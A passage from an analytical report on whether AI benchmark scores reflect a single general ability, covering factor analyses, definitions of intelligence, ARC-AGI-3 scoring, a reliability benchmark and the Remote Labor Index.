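Epoch AI used principal component analysis to look for other patterns in the scores behind the ECI. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then repeats the search on the variation that remains. If benchmarks measured unrelated abilities, no single sum would capture much of the variation.

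The first component captured about half of the variation. All the weights Epoch AI lists for it are positive and fairly similar, so it is close to a plain average of the tests. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has a weight of 0.30, FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 has 0.25, and Tier 4 has 0.19. Tier 4's weight may be lower because most models in the data presumably scored at or near zero on it, which would leave little variation to correlate with other tests.

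The second component was much smaller and only just larger than the one Epoch AI found in random data. Models score high on it if they do well at operating a computer and doing simulated office work but poorly on vision tests and Tier 4 of FrontierMath. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest scores are all Anthropic's Claude models. The five with the lowest scores are all OpenAI's, including GPT-5. The remaining components were no larger than noise.

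Epoch AI's treatment of missing scores may have exaggerated the general factor. Most models have scores on only some of the tests, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with the scores of the five most similar models. A model with an unusual weakness on a test it was never run on would therefore look more typical than it is.

Epoch AI itself points out a bigger problem with all such correlations. If the data cover many years, scores on almost any two benchmarks will correlate, because a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at practically everything. Similarly, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age. A fairer test would compare models released at about the same time, and Epoch AI says that today's models do differ on FrontierMath.

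### Is the general factor just model size?

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suspects that the general factor is mostly a proxy for model size. Larger models, which have more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), tend to do better at everything, so a factor calculated from scores alone could reflect size rather than ability.

His Oxford master's thesis reviews three earlier studies. The largest factor or component in each accounted for from 33% to about 80% of the variation, though the studies used different models and tests and didn't all define the variation the same way. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a factor that contributed to every test in a sample of 591 models, and named it "Artificial General Ability".

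Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models from a public leaderboard on 19 multiple-choice tasks, which range from spotting sarcasm to tracking objects as people swap them. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and model size explained about 47% of the differences between models on that factor. He then built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities and each ability affects the scores through a logistic curve. The dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first contributed most to simple tasks such as counting, the second to tasks needing common sense or a few steps of logic, and the third to long chains of reasoning, which mostly only the largest models could follow. Kearns concludes that the general factor is "illusory".

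His own results don't support attributing the correlation between tasks entirely to size. When he adjusted the scores for size, the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. If size explained all of it, the correlation should have dropped to around zero.

Size also turned out to be a poor predictor by itself. Kearns left out one task at a time and tried to predict the strongest models' scores on it, using the weaker models' scores on that task and what he had learned from the other 18. Size alone gave larger errors on all 19 tasks than either his new method or the older one based on principal components. The average error was 3.56 for size, 1.47 for principal components and 1.16 for his method. A factor that is only a proxy for size couldn't beat size by so much. (The new method's advantage over principal components could easily be due to chance.)

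The dominant factor seems to have split because of the logistic curve, rather than because model size was included. Kearns also tried the curve without size and got nearly the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. All three factors rise with size, so a model that is strong on one will tend to be strong on the others, much as if there were a general factor.

I think Kearns's worry about size also comes partly from treating a cause of general ability as an alternative to it. Hours of training would correlate with any measure of fitness because training makes people fitter, but that doesn't make fitness an illusion. Likewise, bigger models may be better at many tasks because size gives them a general ability. Kearns does show that the number of factors depends heavily on the statistical assumptions. But the data cover only one family of puzzles and open models, many of which are probably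 slightly altered copies of each other. Ilić and Gignac had cut a similar collection of 3,862 models to 591 for that reason.

### How the choice of tests affects the number of abilities

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, looks for separate abilities in models' answers to individual questions. It uses a version of item response theory in which each model can have several abilities and each question can depend on all of them to different degrees. Ai2 fitted it to the answers that 100 open models gave to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six are meant to measure reasoning, and ten are safety tests, many of which check whether a model refuses harmful requests.

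The method used no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. It still produced two main dimensions, which matched general reasoning and safety, and it produced them again each time Ai2 repeated the analysis.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | academic knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 |
| BBH | mixed puzzles | 0.94 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 0.81 |
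| MATH | competition mathematics | 0.70 |
| MuSR | reasoning about long stories | 0.67 |
| BBQ | social bias | 0.85 |
| WMDP | lack of dangerous knowledge | −0.89 |

The last two rows show that a benchmark's name can be misleading. BBQ uses questions designed to elicit stereotypes, but models that reason badly also get them wrong, and its scores are almost uncorrelated with the safety dimension. On WMDP, models score higher for not knowing dangerous facts about biology or hacking, so those with better general reasoning score lower.

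The result only partly supports the idea of one general ability. Science, mathematics and logic puzzles all fell on the same dimension, as the idea predicts. But a second dimension emerged because Ai2 had included ten safety tests, and Ai2 says that a different selection could reveal other abilities. Ten tests of humour or drawing, for example, might have produced a humour or drawing dimension. Even within the reasoning tests, a correlation of 0.70 means that general reasoning accounts for only about half of the differences between models on MATH (0.70² = 0.49). The rest could be due to measurement error or a distinct mathematical ability.

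Ai2 also tested how well the method predicts answers it hasn't seen. Its predictions were right about 79% of the time, compared with 70% for assuming that a model does as well on each question as on the whole benchmark. But the plain average score was slightly better at ranking models on unseen questions. All the models came out by March 2025, so they include no current frontier models.

In a small study of the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam, Sharma and colleagues attribute 99.8% of the common variation to one general factor. This figure is much weaker evidence than it looks. They fitted a model with only one ability, and their formula treats everything that ability doesn't explain as noise, so it can't detect a second one. With 428 questions, the formula also gives a result near 100% almost regardless of the data. If the factor had explained only 9% of the variation on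 each question, the result would still have been 97.7%.

In the same study, a model's estimated ability in mathematics, biology, computer science or the humanities had a correlation of between 0.81 and 0.87 with its ability on the whole test. These correlations are raised somewhat because each subject is part of the whole test, but they are still high. The study also found that HLE's multiple-choice questions measure average models much more precisely than the best ones. The questions are therefore good for showing that a frontier model is better than a weak one, but much less useful for comparing two frontier models.

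### A common factor without a common ability

AI models' scores on different benchmarks could rise together without reflecting one general ability. Literacy, road quality and life expectancy rise together across countries, largely because rich countries pay for all three. A factor analysis of countries would show a strong general factor, even though building better roads doesn't teach people to read. Similarly, an AI developer with a large budget can buy training data for law, coding and chemistry, and its model will improve on all three even if nothing it learns about law helps with chemistry.

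Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on every kind of task, and developers can only raise or fail to raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and long tasks, and its models didn't also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, because they would have less reason to pay for such data in one industry after another if a single general ability determined performance on every task.

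OpenAI says it gave GPT-6 Astra "targeted training for professional environments", and the model's gains over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, were very uneven. Scores rose from 18.1% with Sol to 41.4% with Astra on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, and from 22.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, but only from 59.9% to 60.3% on LifeSciBench, a life-sciences test. Benchmark scores near 60% are sensitive to changes in ability, so a large rise in a single general ability should have visibly raised the LifeSciBench score. LifeSciBench may have faults that hold its scores down, but the simplest explanation is that Astra improved a lot at some things and hardly at all at others.

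Epoch AI points out, however, that early language models beat specialised systems at one language task after another, even though they were trained only to predict the next word of fairly uncurated web text. So at least some of what models learn carries over between tasks, and the disagreement is about how much.

Epoch AI suggests giving models a test unlike anything in their training and seeing whether the general factor predicts their scores. It notes that outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so it is hard to tell which tests are unusual enough. The new tests that become famous are also a biased sample, because people pay more attention to those on which the best models fail.

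Both worlds could lead to very capable systems. In the contingent world, developers would have to pay for every improvement separately, and progress would last only as long as they could get the data and computing power. In the deep world, a model whose FrontierMath score jumps has probably improved at law and engineering too, whereas in the contingent world the jump may only mean that the developer spent more on mathematics.

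A factor also describes how models differ from one another, not how any one of them works. Two models could have the same ECI but quite different strengths. If every model lacks some ability, such as learning a new job over several months, the models don't differ in it, so factor analysis can't detect it. The general factor could therefore be very strong and still leave out much of what people mean by general intelligence.

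### GPT-6 Astra against Claude Fable 5.1

If FrontierMath and HLE measured the same single ability, the more able of two models would have the higher expected score on both. The table OpenAI published with Astra in September 2026 doesn't fit this pattern.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, v2 | 97.6% | 87.8% | 73.2% |
| HLE, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% | 63.6% |
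| GPQA Diamond | 96.0% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 31.4% | 26.9% |

Astra is nearly ten points ahead of Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath and nearly eight behind on HLE. Chance could explain the FrontierMath gap. The percentages are consistent with Astra solving 40 of 41 scored problems and Fable solving 36, and if the two models were equally good, Astra would get a lead that large about one time in ten. The HLE gap is too big for chance to explain, because with 2,500 questions the margin of error on the difference is under three points.

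The comparison with Claude Opus 5 is more convincing. Opus 5 solved ten fewer FrontierMath problems than Astra, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance, but scored more than six points higher on HLE.

The scores may differ for reasons other than ability. "With tools" can mean different search engines and different amounts of computing time. OpenAI ran its own models in its research environment and reports the best score at any effort setting. A model with a better search tool could also find more of HLE's published answers. But Fable also leads by eight points on HLE-Diamond when later versions of the two models are compared, so the gap is less likely to be a quirk of one test run.

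If the gap is real, it probably comes from knowledge outside mathematics. Mathematics makes up 41% of HLE, and Astra should do at least as well as Fable on that part if its FrontierMath lead carries over. Astra would then have to be at least 13 points behind on the rest of the exam to end up 7.8 points behind overall (7.8 / 0.59). The Claudiness pattern fits the Claude models' weaker results on Tier 4, but under that pattern they should also lead on computer use and office work, and Astra is ahead of Fable on AutomationBench.

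This is consistent with the high correlations across the whole range of models. Height predicts who can play basketball well in the general population, but much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall. In the same way, the general factor easily separates Astra and Fable from the models of 2024 but doesn't help much in choosing between them. In OpenAI's table, Astra leads Fable 5.1 on all 14 individual capability benchmarks, other than HLE, that have scores for both. But OpenAI chose the benchmarks, so this isn't strong evidence for a single ranking.

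The models ranked in a different order on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines various tests. On the version in OpenAI's table, Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 and Astra 61.2, only 0.3 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. On 4 September, after revising some of the tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) still had Fable in the lead but put Astra four points above Sol. By 9 September, Astra was six points above Sol and level with Fable. Astra was less than a week old, so its rise presumably came from changes to the index.

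## What would a test of general intelligence have to measure?

A general factor can miss whatever the tests leave out, so we need a definition of general intelligence to decide what a test should include. Researchers have proposed several definitions, and they require quite different tests.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent can be a person, an animal or a program. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and a reward, such as a game of chess that pays out for a win. Nobody tells the agent what the goal is, so it has to learn this from the rewards. The formula is

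Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, which is at most 1. The sum covers every such environment that a computer could simulate. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has a high K. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count more.

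Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. For example, most people expect 10 to follow 2, 4, 6, 8, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the emphasis on many environments but rejects the preference for simplicity. The objection is reasonable because the problems people care about may not have short descriptions.

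A system with one narrow skill scores very low whatever the weights. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a high reward in the chess environment and almost nothing anywhere else. Legg and Hutter show that it would rank below a crude program that merely records which actions have led to reward and usually repeats them. A system that could solve all of FrontierMath and do nothing else would do as badly as Deep Blue.

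Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that turning the definition into a practical test is "not straightforward". The definition still shows that such a test would need a great variety of environments where the agent acts, sees what happens and does better next time. In HLE and FrontierMath, the question states the goal, and the model never finds out whether its answer was right. Running Python code gives it feedback only about its own calculations.

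### Chollet's learning efficiency

Legg and Hutter's formula ignores how much the agent knew beforehand. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that such knowledge is the main reason skill is a poor guide to intelligence in machines. Developers can give a program almost any level of skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. We can infer that a strong human chess player is intelligent because nobody is born knowing chess, so the player must have used a general ability to learn it. This inference fails for a program built to play chess, and Riemer and Peter make a similar argument about models and the bar exam.

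Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For each task, the measure is roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant information the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and is higher the more the test differs from what the system practised on. If two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, but one needed four times as much information, it scores a quarter as high. The full measure averages this over many tasks and gives valuable tasks more weight. It also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly either.

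A language model has been trained on a vast amount of mathematics before it attempts FrontierMath, though outsiders can't estimate how much. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. By that definition, the rise in FrontierMath scores could mean that models have become better learners or only that developers trained them on more mathematics.

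Chollet doesn't claim that his is the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. Another objection is practical. A system that learns very slowly, but has already learned nearly all the intellectual work that people do, would score badly on Chollet's measure. It would still count as AGI under this report's working definition, and employers would hardly care how much data it had needed.

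### A battery of human tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Dan Hendrycks and Long Phan worked on both this paper and HLE, but the paper's definition gives little weight to the kind of question HLE contains.

"A Definition of AGI" takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of factor analysis of human test results. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The last column of the table compares each ability with what Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath test.

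| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Covered by HLE or FrontierMath? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | HLE, but mostly specialist knowledge |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | reading only |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | both, far above the level required |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | partly, mainly deduction |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | only indirectly |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | no |
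| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% | partly, through HLE's recall questions |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% | a little, through HLE's figures |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% | no |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | no |

GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics on the battery in October 2025, when GPT-5 Pro could solve only 13% of FrontierMath's Tier 4. The battery stops at calculus because that is roughly as far as a well-educated adult gets, so the rise on Tier 4 from 13% to nearly 100% would have added nothing to the AGI score. By this definition, most of the progress measured by FrontierMath came after AI had already passed the human standard in mathematics.

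Long-term memory storage, on which both models scored zero, is the ability to keep learning from recent experience. One sample task is to recall what topic came up in a conversation yesterday, and another is to apply a formatting standard that people discussed earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues say that developers work around this weakness by having a model reread a huge amount of text each time. This works for a few hours of material but becomes slow and unreliable when a job depends on weeks of it.

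The total can mislead, as they admit. A system could score 90% overall but zero on memory storage, a kind of amnesia that would rule it out for many jobs. The equal weights are a matter of judgment, and so is some of the marking, since people grade the tasks by hand and could reach different scores. Copying the list of human abilities also brings in some odd requirements. In one speed test, the system must draw as many circles as it can with a mouse in 20 seconds, which is hardly essential to general intelligence.

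### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Shane Legg also worked on Google DeepMind's newer proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which is much closer to a set of human tests than to his formula. It lists ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Generation includes speech, movement and operating a computer. Metacognition is awareness and control of one's own thinking, and executive functions include planning and resisting a tempting wrong response.

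Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. This would supply the human baseline that HLE lacks. They would report the share of these people that the system beats on each of the ten faculties, without adding the results together. They also want private questions, an outside audit and several task formats per faculty, so that the result doesn't depend on a quirk of one format.

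Burnell and colleagues cite the HLE paper as an example of a useful existing benchmark, but only for problem solving. HLE's calibration error also gives some evidence about metacognition, since it measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and conclude that existing benchmarks aren't enough to assess a system's cognitive abilities reliably.

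So far this is a plan for a test. The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems, and *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), dated one day later, announced a public contest to build the evaluations. ARC-AGI-3 already tests learning, one of the missing faculties, over short periods.

### What a player of ARC-AGI-3 sees

Chollet published the first ARC puzzles with his 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles, which take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. A year later, the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, replaced the puzzles with games.

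The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. The player gets no explanation of the controls, the rules or the goal. A model is told in a short prompt that it is playing a game and should try to win, and a person gets no instructions for the game either.

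The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, not even green for "go". They rely only on what people probably know from birth or soon after, for example that objects don't vanish and that some things pursue goals. The first level is easy and teaches the basic move. Later levels combine several rules, so a player who got through an early level by luck will usually get stuck.

There are 25 public games and two private sets of 55, one for testing commercial models and one for a competition. The private games are harder and deliberately different from the public ones. Academic researchers generally can't use them, so *Schema* (2026), a paper on game-playing agents, reports results for the 25 public games, which have 183 levels in total. ARC Prize warns that scores on the public games are not a valid measure of progress towards AGI, because developers can prepare for those games.

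ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that every game is within human reach, though an average person wouldn't score 100%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. Many games had six or more successful players.

### How the scoring compares moves

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by their number of actions and takes roughly the middle one as the human baseline. If that person needed h actions and the model needed a, then

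level score = (h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Squaring the ratio punishes models that try everything until something works.

Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. A model that matched the baseline on the first three levels, took twice as many actions on the fourth and failed the fifth would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47%. The final score is the average over all games.

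This explains some of the very low scores at launch. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.40%, GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and Grok 4.20 with 0.10%. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, using four times as many actions as a human, would get about 0.4%. A model could therefore score 0.50% by starting many games inefficiently and finishing none, as well as by winning one game in 200.

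The score counts only actions in the game, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. Human testers had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and earned $5 for each one they solved, so they had more reason to finish quickly than to save moves. This probably makes the human baseline easier to beat than if the testers had been paid to minimize moves.

### Why GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

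In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the 55 semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
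| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter differ in what the model retains from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, it retains only the notes it writes, and the rest of its reasoning is lost. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the hidden reasoning and condense the conversation when it gets too long.

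With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, so the setting hardly mattered. With the Standard harness, the best reasoning-effort setting scored 45 points higher than the worst. Astra therefore lost points with the Standard harness much more because it failed to keep track of the game than because it couldn't work out the rules. On the games it solved with both harnesses, Astra also used about half as many tokens with the Provider Adapter.

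There are good arguments for the lower figure. All companies' models face the same conditions under the Standard harness, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to work under them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before the launch, lists memory among the abilities the games were meant to require. If a company's software does that part of the test for the model, the software shouldn't get credit for a general ability.

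But the human testers could remember what they had just done, and the features in the Provider Adapter weren't written for these games. ARC Prize originally objected to harnesses that were written for them. In its tests, a harness made by researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they admit this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

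ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The 62.7% is fairer to compare with the 0.50% from March, when models also had to rely on what they had written in earlier replies, while the 99.9% is fairer for comparing Astra with people, who keep their memories as they play.

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer actions even after models learned to finish the games. People are still much cheaper. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while a human tester cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

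### Why ARC Prize doesn't call this AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people, but ARC Prize says the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world". It adds that it warned at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

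A sceptic could call this moving the goalposts. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper even describes the gap between AI and human intelligence as "definitionally a moving target", so ARC Prize will look for a new weakness whenever models overcome the last one. Chollet answered this complaint in 2019, when he argued that the only skill that demonstrates intelligence is learning across a broad range of tasks. ARC-AGI-3 was meant to test that skill, so ARC Prize can't dismiss a high score as easily as it could a chess victory.

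The games are fairly narrow, however. They all use the same grid and the same few controls, and most people who finish one do so in less than ten minutes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, warns that tests in Chollet's tradition may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* places tasks like ARC's under on-the-spot reasoning in its test battery. GPT-5 already had seven of the ten points for that ability, so full marks would have raised its total only from 57% to 60%. Learning a game in a few minutes also isn't evidence that a system can learn a job over several months.

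Chollet seems to have been more doubtful in the spring. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper, which lists him as the benchmark's designer, argued in April that reasoning models could automate a field only if they had enough knowledge of it and a way to check answers exactly. The benchmark's games were not supposed to meet those conditions. Either Astra can adapt to new situations better than this view allows, or its training had covered enough similar games to make the benchmark's games familiar. Chollet reviewed an early version of ARC Prize's report on Astra, which calls the model "a noticeable step-function change" and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not AGI.

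### Humanity's First Exam and reliability

These definitions mostly concern how well a system does on average. Legg and Hutter use expected reward, Chollet uses average skill, and Burnell and colleagues treat differences between repeated runs as a source of uncertainty. But when we say that someone has an ability, part of what we mean is that they can use it reliably. A person who can add up a bill, for example, can generally do it every time.

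*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark designed to measure this. Google released the benchmark in November 2026. It has 544 easy prompts in 136 families, each made up of four variations on one question. In one example, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

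Researchers can score repeated attempts in two opposite ways. The lenient measure is pass@k, which needs only one right answer in k attempts. The strict one, pass^k, is the chance that all k are right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A model that is right 80% of the time has a 99.8% chance of getting at least one of four attempts right (pass@4), but only a 41% chance of getting all four right (pass^4). Pass@k is useful when someone can check the answers and keep the good one, as with a mathematical proof, while pass^k matters more when nobody is checking.

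The five best models answered 96–98% of the prompts correctly in a single attempt. The strict family score requires a model to get all four prompts right in all four runs. On this measure, the five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% on the lenient version. For the weakest of the 18 models, the two scores differed by 80 points.

The fall from 97% to 85.8% is much smaller than it would have been if errors were independent. In that case, a model with a 97% chance of getting each answer right would have a 61% chance (0.97^16) of getting all 16 right, and would make at least one mistake in about 53 of the 136 families. The actual number is about 19. At 97% accuracy, a model makes about 65 mistakes in the 2,176 answers, so the affected families average between three and four mistakes each.

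The mistakes therefore cluster in certain questions. The model is very dependable on the rest, which helps users who can recognise the risky ones. Asking again is less useful for catching mistakes, because a model that has failed a question once is more likely than usual to fail it again. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped much less than it did with text and symbols. Few of HLE's questions include a figure, and FrontierMath tests mathematics, so neither would reveal much of this weakness.

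As with HLE, the organisers selected questions that models had failed, so the 97% doesn't estimate how often models get easy questions right in general. At least one of five models had to fail each family's original question at least once in four tries. The question also needed "shock value", meaning that a failure would look absurd. The same models would presumably do better on an ordinary selection of easy questions.

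People make mistakes on easy questions too. Someone who had to count mugs and read neon signs 16 times might well miscount once, so we can't judge how bad 85.8% is without knowing how people would score under the same strict rule. The exam shows that frontier models still have specific weak spots on simple tasks, which makes it harder to claim that they can do nearly everything people can, even if they are right far more often than wrong.

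### Does every test become a target?

Once a test becomes well known, developers soon start to improve their models on it. ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for about five years, but ARC-AGI-3 went from 0.50% to 99.9% under one of its harnesses in less than six months. Humanity's First Exam may not stay difficult for long either. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress by frontier models over the previous six months, before the public had seen the exam.

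ARC Prize has evidence that models' training covered its earlier puzzles. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only grids of numbers and never mentioned ARC, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper also explains how a developer could prepare a model without seeing the private puzzles. The developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, keep the solutions that a program confirms, and train on the reasoning that led to them. New puzzles would then be largely familiar to the trained model. The same approach could work for games, although it should help less if the private games are very different from the public ones.

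A test score can still be meaningful when the test-taker has trained for the test. A runner who trains for a marathon and finishes it in three hours really can run a marathon in three hours. Similarly, FrontierMath can still measure mathematical ability when models are trained to do well on it, provided they learn methods and not the answers.

The objection is much stronger for tests of general intelligence, because they are supposed to show how a system handles tasks it hasn't prepared for. Preparation can raise the score without improving that ability. Hendrycks and colleagues try to reduce the problem by defining their tasks in words and letting evaluators use the best questions available at the time, including rephrased old ones. Burnell and colleagues want to keep the questions private. Both ideas help against memorised answers, but neither stops a developer from training on the same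 type of task.

Google is asking the public to submit new questions that current models get wrong by 15 December 2026. This will keep Humanity's First Exam difficult, but it repeats the selection that made HLE's early scores low. A model could improve steadily at everyday questions while its score on each new edition stayed the same, because the organisers would keep removing the questions it had learned to answer.

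Scores from months after a test's release tend to overstate how well models adapt, so a better measure of generality is a model's first score on a test that didn't exist when its developer trained it. For ARC-AGI-3, that is the 0.50% from March rather than Astra's results in September. First scores tend to understate how well models adapt, however, because a model can fail for trivial reasons. With the Duke harness, Opus 4.6 could handle at least one game on which it had scored zero.

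ARC Prize is considering what to test in its next benchmark, and open-ended innovation is one possibility. If Astra did well on an unfamiliar test of open-ended innovation without further training, that would be stronger evidence of general intelligence than its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

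## Do high scores predict performance at real work?

An employer can find out whether a model can do a job by giving it the job and looking at the result, without having to define general intelligence. The obvious way to test the predictive validity of HLE and FrontierMath is to check whether models with higher scores also do better at paid tasks that weren't written as exam questions.

Exam scores can rank two models correctly but still poorly predict how much work either can do. Similarly, a medical school's class ranking may well predict who will become the best surgeon without showing whether anyone in the class is ready to operate.

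### The Remote Labor Index

The two organisations that made HLE, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, also built one of the most direct tests of AI on paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects in fields such as architecture, product design, video, audio and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, who sold samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed to do the work and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

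Mazeika and colleagues built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) without work that would be hard to judge fairly, such as tutoring, team projects and search-engine optimisation, which takes months to show results. The exclusions they describe don't depend on whether models could do the work, so the RLI should avoid the filtering that lowered HLE's first scores. They keep 230 of the projects private.

Three human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. To pass, the AI's work has to satisfy the brief at least as well as the professional's version. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

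The evaluators agreed on 94.4% of the verdicts, but two people who each accepted 2.5% of the results at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex.

In October 2025, the best system was Manus, a commercial AI agent, which completed 2.5% of the projects, or six. These were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%, so Manus mostly completed cheaper projects. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects, but in the same month it scored 57% on the test battery in *A Definition of AGI*. Even a test designed to measure general intelligence was therefore a poor guide to the share of freelance work a model could do.

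Many of the failures had little to do with expert knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' comments from roughly 400 judgments and found poor quality in 45.6% of the results, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. A result could have several faults. One system delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In some projects, a house changed appearance from one 3D view to the next. The successes included sound effects for a retro video game, logos, reports and interactive charts.

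### From 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year

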